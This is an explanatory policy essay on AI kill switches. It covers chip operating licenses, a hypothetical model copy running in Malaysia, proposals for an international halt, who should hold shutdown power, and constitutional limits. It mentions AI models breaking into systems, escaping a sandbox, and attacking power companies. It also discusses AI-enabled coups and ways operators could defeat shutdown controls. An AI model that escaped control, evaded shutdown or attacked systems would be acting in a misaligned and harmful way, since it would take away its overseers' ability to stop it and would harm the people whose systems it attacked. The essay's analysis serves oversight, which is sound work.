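Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". Another group of experts, working with a Cambridge University research center, suggested a similar design. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a small extra processor would hold a digital certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically, and a chip might disable itself if someone tampered with it.

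A license of this kind could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and stores the authority's public key in it.
2. The authority signs a short message with the chip's identity and an expiry date.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs until that date.
4. If no new license arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

A command to switch off has to reach the chip, so an operator could defeat it by disconnecting the data center from the internet. An expiring license would stop even a disconnected chip, unless the operator could turn back the chip's clock.

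A chip license could remain effective no matter how Ostrel changed its company or its model. It could also stop copies of published weights if they ran on licensed chips. But the authority would have to know which chips were running the model, and it couldn't learn that from the license.

CNAS acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A chip's owner has physical possession of it and can spend months trying to break its protection. No law requires such licenses, and the Chip Security Act's basic requirement is only to verify whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden.

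### A copy in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought 800 advanced Nvidia chips in 2025 and later received a copy of Ostrel's model, which it offers to local customers. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security orders Ostrel to shut the model down. Ostrel stops its servers in Virginia, but the Malaysian company keeps its copy running.

Export controls might have prevented the copying, but only with a special letter like the one in June. The November rule formally removed model weights from the list of controlled items. Once the copy exists, American officials have few ways to stop it.

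| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it stop this copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to an American cloud provider | No dedicated law | No, because a Malaysian company owns the machines |
| License for rented computing | In force | No, because the customers are Malaysian |
| License for chips sent to Malaysia | In force | No, because the chips arrived before the rule |
| Location check | Required by Nvidia for some customers; bill pending | No, because the chips are where they should be |
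| Chip operating license | Proposed | No, because chips sold in 2025 don't have the mechanism |

If a Chinese company rented all 800 chips, the November rule would apply even though the chips were sold before the rule existed. But the company could stay below the limit by renting 700, unless it also rented from a linked data center. With 700 chips it could still serve a great many users, because a terabyte of weights fits in the memory of about eight H200 chips.

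BIS could put pressure on the Malaysian company by adding it to the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American technology. On November 23, it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company suspected of diverting chips to China, and six other Southeast Asian companies. The Malaysian company might give up one model to keep its supply of new chips, or it might decide it already had enough chips.

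The most direct remedy is an order from the Malaysian government, which can send police to the building. The government may also be able to find the building, since Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American officials could ask Malaysia for help, but Malaysia could refuse.

### Objections to controls built into chips

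Nvidia objects to hardware controls mainly because attackers could seize them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control would help hackers. He distinguished this from software that customers choose to install, such as a tool for finding a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence is closer to that kind of software, though some customers can no longer choose whether to install it.

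An expiring license is safer than an off command. Suppose each license lasts 30 days and the chip gets a new one every week. An attacker who took the licensing server offline would have to keep it offline for more than three weeks before any chip stopped. A thief with the signing key could defeat the control by issuing licenses that keep chips running, but this wouldn't shut down a hospital. Officials who withheld renewals would also have to wait more than three weeks for chips to stop. That might be acceptable in a long dispute with a defiant operator, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent breaking into power companies. Shorter licenses would stop chips sooner but give the authority less time to repair a fault.

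Foreign buyers also have good reason to avoid chips that another government can disable. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. A government that bought licensed chips would depend on Washington's goodwill to keep its services running, so it might pay more for a slower chip made elsewhere.

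Supporters can reply that few companies can make competitive chips, and CNAS wanted the countries with access to these chips to agree to build the mechanism into every chip. The Match Act, which is also in the defense package, would slow the growth of Chinese alternatives by pressing American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. This reply is fairly persuasive for location checks, which burden honest buyers little, but less so for licenses, which would give buyers a lasting reason to pay for alternatives.

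Chip controls are also likely to harm other customers. A data center may use the same chips for Ostrel's model in the morning and a hospital's scans in the afternoon, and a lapsed license would stop both. With a few weeks' notice, the data center could move its other customers to different chips, but in an emergency it would not have time. Cloud providers and operators can be more precise. Salesforce's MuleSoft division, for example, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, session or agent without suspending a whole company.

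None of this helps much with chips already in use. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip needed a license, older chips would still provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. Training a new frontier model on unlicensed chips would gradually become harder, but a few old machines would still be enough to run a stolen copy of an existing model.

### Proposals for an international halt

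Under some proposals, governments would prepare to jointly halt AI computing. ControlAI suggests that a leader with evidence that models of a certain size are catastrophically dangerous could alert other leaders, and they would all shut down systems trained with a similar amount of computing power. It compares the arrangement to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. In 2025, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, proposed that governments build the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI work worldwide and eventually use them to coordinate a halt.

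Governments can warn each other through a hotline, but each would still have to believe the warning and be able to act on it. A government might suspect a rival of raising a false alarm to slow down competing companies, or of secretly keeping its own systems running. Sharing evidence would help governments judge whether an alarm was real, and inspections would help them detect systems still running in secret.

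Chip licenses could in theory enforce a halt, but countries would have to agree on who signs them. If every chip needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut down the other's data centers. If either signature were enough, neither government could make the other stop. Countries would probably find it easier to control their own chips and admit foreign inspectors to check that those chips were off.

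The inspectors would need to know how many chips each country had. Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act could help, because it would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. The committee's version makes those records optional, and the records would not cover chips that stayed in the United States or that China made for itself.

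## Whether a government executive should hold the power

Laws, chip controls and orders to cloud providers can stop an AI system only if someone has the right to give the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that right to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss, while Anthropic's draft bill would give it to a judge. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the June order showed that the US government was able and willing to stop a frontier model, but left unclear who should decide, on what evidence, and how the public would know the decision was justified.

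### The argument for executive power

The argument for giving the power to the executive, meaning the president and the departments under him, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI systems can do catastrophic harm.
2. The companies that make them have reasons to delay stopping them.
3. An emergency leaves no time for legislation or a trial.
4. Therefore an elected executive must be able to act.

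The break-ins of 2026 are the best evidence that AI systems can do serious harm. The op-ed from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. But the break-ins caused no known deaths, so the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe still rests mostly on forecasts. AP reports that Amodei said in 2025 there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

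Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, attributes the Hugging Face breach to poor engineering, not runaway AI. The Indian Express reports his view that OpenAI's sandbox was "very badly engineered" and that any harm goes back to how people built and deployed the system. He may be right, but a hospital that loses its records to an escaped model suffers the same harm whatever the cause. His objection matters more for the choice of remedy, because if most incidents result from careless engineering, inspections would prevent more harm than an emergency power.

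The claim that companies will delay rests on their incentives. Suppose a laboratory with revenue of $40 billion a year finds a flaw that has a 5 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage over the next week. The expected damage is $2.5 billion. Closing for the week would cost the laboratory about $770 million in revenue. If it expects courts to make it pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss from staying open is $250 million, so it expects to come out ahead by staying open. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told the BBC that most laboratories can already shut down their systems, but that lawmakers would need to make such safeguards mandatory.

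But the president may also have reasons to delay. AP reports that Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine for the stock market. An administration that shares a company's interest in keeping a model running may not stop it, so giving the power to the executive alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that Congress can take several years to act. A full trial can take just as long, but judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side. In certain emergencies, American wiretap law lets investigators start listening without a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours. An emergency therefore justifies letting an official act before a judge has ruled, but not letting the official's order continue for weeks without a ruling.

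The conclusion also needs a reason to prefer an elected executive over any other fast decision-maker. Alexander Hamilton gave the classic one in 1788, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it approvingly in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Hamilton argued that a single leader could act with "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", while a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a president wrongly shuts down a model, or fails to shut down a dangerous one, voters know whom to blame.

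Voters can hold an executive accountable for a shutdown only if they can tell whether it was the right decision. That is hard to judge, because no disaster follows either a shutdown that prevented one or a shutdown that was never needed. Much of the evidence may also be classified. In addition, a president in his second term can't run again, and the secretary who signs the order is not elected. These are good reasons to require published findings and an outside reviewer.

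### What an executive could do with the power

A government that can stop a model could use that power to punish a company for its politics. There is reason to suspect this in 2026, because Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic largely because of its public criticism. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, called him "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. Rozenshtein notes that when the June export order arrived, Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. A different department issued the order, and hostility doesn't rule out a real security problem. But a company that knows officials dislike it can't easily tell a safety order from a reprisal, and neither can its competitors.

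An official may not need to issue an order to change how a model behaves. Suppose a White House adviser phones a developer to complain that its chatbot is unfair to the president, and mentions that the department is reviewing the company's safeguards. The developer might retrain the model that week. In a 2024 case involving the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials violate the First Amendment if they coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress someone's views. But the developer would have to prove that the call was a threat, and be willing to risk suing a regulator that could shut down its main product.

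Officials can also be captured or wrong. According to Rasser, the June order began when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also competes with it. Rasser considers this a clear example of capture, because the outcome depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". That seems a little strong, since Amazon had a legitimate reason to report a flaw and there is no evidence that it wanted a shutdown. The lack of independent checking is a more serious problem. The government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

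The most serious objection is that advanced AI could let a leader seize power without needing other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could do this. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that outperform human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could end leaders' dependence on such people.

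Davidson and colleagues identify three routes to an AI-enabled coup. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that other people then trust. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely to attempt a coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) adds a slower version, "autocratisation", in which an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

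This is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, and no one has yet staged such a coup. But the people who might attempt one include the heads of AI companies, so leaving all control with the companies wouldn't remove the danger. Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and that each needs checks.

### Stopping a system and directing it

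These objections apply much more strongly to a power to direct AI systems than to a power to stop them. A leader who plans to seize power needs systems that work for him, and a stop order only takes a system away. A direction order could give him a model that searches for critics or plans arrests, and that would keep doing so after his human staff resigned.

Mistakes are also easier to notice and reverse when the order is to stop. Millions of users knew within hours that Fable 5 was gone. If a secretary had instead ordered Anthropic to make the model give evasive answers about a war, users might not have noticed for months. But a stop order is probably more effective for retaliation, because it cuts off a company's revenue at once.

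In practice, the power to shut down a model can also become a power to direct it, because an official can offer to restore the model in return for changes. Anthropic's promises to officials before Fable 5 came back may have been an example. A law could limit such bargaining by letting officials demand only changes that address the danger named in the shutdown order, and by requiring them to publish their conditions.

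A stop order could also help create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. If a president shut down every frontier model for the public while the military kept using its own copies, the government would have capabilities that nobody else had. A finding that a model is too dangerous to run should therefore normally cover the government's copies too, and a judge should have to approve any exception.

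The same reasoning suggests that someone outside the executive should be able to stop the executive's own systems. Amodei proposes this for fully autonomous weapons. Courts or a legal review panel could have "their finger on an 'off switch'", or the weapons could be trained to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both. He would also ban their domestic use and give anyone facing adverse government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Training alone would be a weak safeguard against a president who could order the systems retrained. A separate physical control matters more, though a court would still need someone willing to carry out its order.

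### What the US Constitution allows

#### Major questions

A president generally needs a statute to shut down a private company's product. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's claim that he could seize steel mills without one during the Korean War. The question in 2026 is how clearly the statute must grant the power.

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization for claims of vast power. In February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act didn't let the president impose tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains that only three of the six, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine.

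Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). He also suggested that courts should be skeptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). According to an analysis in Lawfare, the opinion means that the doctrine can apply to power Congress delegated to the president, but not to power the Constitution gives the president directly.

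The June order used delegated power, so the doctrine could apply to it. Legion, an Anthropic customer, argued this in its lawsuit. The government could answer that a letter to one company about two models is a much smaller claim of power than tariffs on most of the world's trade. Legion could reply that the same reading of the export statute would let the department require licenses for foreign access to every AI service. A challenger would need votes from justices who don't use the doctrine, so it would be safer to argue as well that the ordinary meaning of the statute doesn't cover remote use.

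The Kill Switch bill would largely avoid this problem because Congress would expressly grant the power. The problem would remain for any power the bill doesn't mention. For example, a secretary who used the bill to order a company to retrain a model's political answers would be claiming a power that Congress never clearly gave.

#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking a person's or company's property without due process of law. Due process usually means notice and a hearing beforehand, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the interior secretary close a dangerous mine immediately. The mine's owner could request temporary relief and get a decision within five days.

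The Kill Switch bill has a similar five-day deadline for the secretary's answer, so the first week of an order would probably survive a challenge. An order that continued for months with no further review would be more vulnerable. The company's case would be stronger still if the government didn't explain the order. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site. The judges held that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even though the case concerned national security.

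The June letter gave Anthropic no specifics, which is hard to reconcile with that ruling. The government's best answer would be that nobody has a constitutional right to export, and courts have long been reluctant to recognize one. That argument wouldn't help the government defend an order to stop serving Americans.

#### Free speech

Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's replies as speech. But a developer's choices about what its model should say look more like editing, which the First Amendment protects, and users have an interest in receiving the answers.

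Even if the answers are speech, a stop order may be lawful when the reason for it has nothing to do with what the model says. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because prostitution was taking place there. An order to stop an agent that is breaking into hospital computers resembles that case, while an order to stop a chatbot because it criticizes the government does not. The June order falls between the two, because the government feared the code that Fable might write, and working cyberattack code is text that can also be used to carry out an attack.

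An order directing how a model answers would face the hardest constitutional test. Courts presume that a rule is unconstitutional if it singles out speech for its content, and the government has to show that nothing narrower would protect a compelling interest. The government might be able to show this for an order covering nerve agent recipes, but not for one covering opinions about a president.

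#### Control of independent agencies

A common proposal is to give the power to an independent regulator, whose leaders the president can't fire for refusing an improper order. The U.S. Supreme Court made that much harder on June 29, 2026, when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three.

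The majority held that the commission uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. It also held that the president must be able to remove at will the people who use that power. An agency that could order a company to shut down a model would be using executive power too.

The Court left some exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its link to a distinct historical tradition. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while she contested her dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow. According to Ballotpedia, Roberts wrote that siding with Trump at that stage would reduce her protection to "little more than at-will employment".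 Justice Thomas, in a dissent quoted by the ABA Journal, called the decision "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch". A new AI regulator is unlikely to get the same treatment, since it has no comparable history and the Court was closely divided even over a central bank.

Congress might be able to protect evaluators from dismissal if their agency only tests models and publishes its findings, because the majority distinguished executive powers from ones "of an investigative and informative nature". The majority didn't settle where the boundary lies, but Congress probably can't protect an official who acts on those findings. Nor can Congress reserve a veto for itself, because the Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983. That leaves judges, who serve for life, as the only federal decision-makers whom the president clearly can't fire.

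### Who should decide

The designs differ in speed and in the abuse they allow. The times below are estimates.

| Design | Time to a first order | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|
| One secretary | Hours | Retaliation, or protecting a favored company |
| Regulator with fixed terms | Hours to days | Pressure from a president who can fire its leaders; capture by industry |
| Court order requested by the government | Hours to days | Selective requests, or one-sided evidence in the first hours |
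| Several secretaries jointly | Hours to a day | The same as one secretary if the president controls them all |
| One secretary, with automatic expiry unless a judge extends the order | Hours | Short shutdowns as punishment, or repeated orders |

Requiring several signatures has some value even if one president appoints all the signers. Each may ask for evidence, and firing one who refuses to sign would attract attention. But the requirement also gives the president's allies more chances to block an order against a company they favor.

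Amodei wants a system like the one that lets the Federal Aviation Administration ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a certain computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks and based on the test results. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Limiting the power to the four risks would protect against political orders, because a secretary couldn't shut down a model over its opinions. But Amodei's essay leaves open which official would decide and what exactly would prevent favoritism. Anthropic later drafted a bill under which a judge would decide.

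Rasser, a technology policy specialist writing in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, proposes a review agency built on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have up to 72 hours to check the specific claim against its earlier tests. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to get independent validation and publish a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

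The agency would also have intermediate options. For a narrow jailbreak, it could require a patch and monitoring. For a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, it could restrict access and require better logging. It would reserve temporary restrictions for high-risk capabilities with weak safeguards, and emergency orders for acute threats. This is a clear improvement on what happened in June, although the dispute would then be about how to classify the risk. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak needed only a patch, while by the government's, it might have justified an emergency order.

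To prevent capture, Rasser suggests staggered fixed terms for the agency's leaders, unclassified findings, limits on moving to jobs in industry, several competing evaluators, public funding and a date on which the agency's authority ends unless Congress renews it. Rasser's article appeared about three weeks after *Slaughter* but doesn't address the ruling, under which fixed terms would no longer stop a president from firing the leaders. A president could therefore pressure them to withhold approval from a company he disliked. The other safeguards don't depend on job protection, so the plan would still be worth having, but it would have to rely more on judicial review.

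Klaassen and Frazier ask in the title of their article whether anyone should have a license to kill AI. The answer depends partly on what an order would stop and for how long. A single secretary is a tolerable choice for suspending one agent's account for three days after a break-in, but a poor one for ending all access to a model indefinitely. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested to Axios that assessors should regularly examine the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. That would give whoever decides some initial evidence, including on unreleased models.

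The Trump administration has described a more modest role. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk. He also said there is "no magical kill switch" to stop rival countries if the United States slows down. That is a fair argument against a general pause, but not against stopping one system that is already attacking someone.

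The best design in the table is a secretary's order that expires unless a judge extends it. The secretary could order a 72-hour stop on a written finding, and a repeat order would need new evidence. A mistaken three-day order would cost the laboratory with $40 billion in revenue about $330 million in sales, compared with almost $2 billion for one that lasted 18 days, as the June order did. The judge should also ask whether rival models have the same flaw, since an order against only one of several models that share it suggests a motive other than safety.

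This design doesn't help if the secretary refuses to act. A court can't act on its own, because someone has to bring the case, and *Slaughter* treats the decision to sue on the government's behalf as an executive power. Congress could let state attorneys general ask a federal judge for an emergency order as well. That would give fifty more officials a chance to misuse the law, but each would still have to persuade a judge.

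### People outside the United States

The June order targeted foreigners, who had no vote on the officials behind it and very little chance to challenge it. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A hospital in Leeds that loses access to Fable can ask its own government to complain to Washington. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order cut Britain off without warning, and argues that relying on technology a foreign government can withdraw by letter puts national security and the economy at risk.

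Other governments can't fix this with their own shutdown power. The European Commission can restrict an American model in Europe, but it can't make the US government restore one. Britain has export-control powers that might cover AI, but they would let ministers stop British technology from leaving the country, which wouldn't keep American technology available. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch. Its headline gives the argument that American systems would overwhelm the country anyway.

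An official can't consult dozens of governments in an hour, which is the case for ignoring foreign users in an emergency. But a law could require the secretary to consider harm abroad, tell allied governments when an order takes effect, and exempt hospitals or other essential users when the danger doesn't come from them. These requirements wouldn't slow the first order much. An American customer with staff abroad could also raise those employees' interests in court, as Legion tried to do for its staff in Canada.

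Rasser proposes that allied countries recognize one another's security evaluations, starting with the ten governments in an international network on AI measurement and later adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. This would let allies see more of the evidence and spare companies duplicate tests. It wouldn't give allies a say in an American order, so their protection would still depend mainly on American courts and on Washington's wish to keep its customers.

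CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would undercut American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device whose keys the US government would have held, and few customers wanted it. The comparison is imperfect, because Washington was able to cut off foreign users in June without a kill switch law, and a law with deadlines and judges might reassure those users. Rasser expects unpredictable shutdowns to push buyers toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Many of those models are open-weight, so an order from Washington couldn't stop foreign buyers' copies even in a real emergency.
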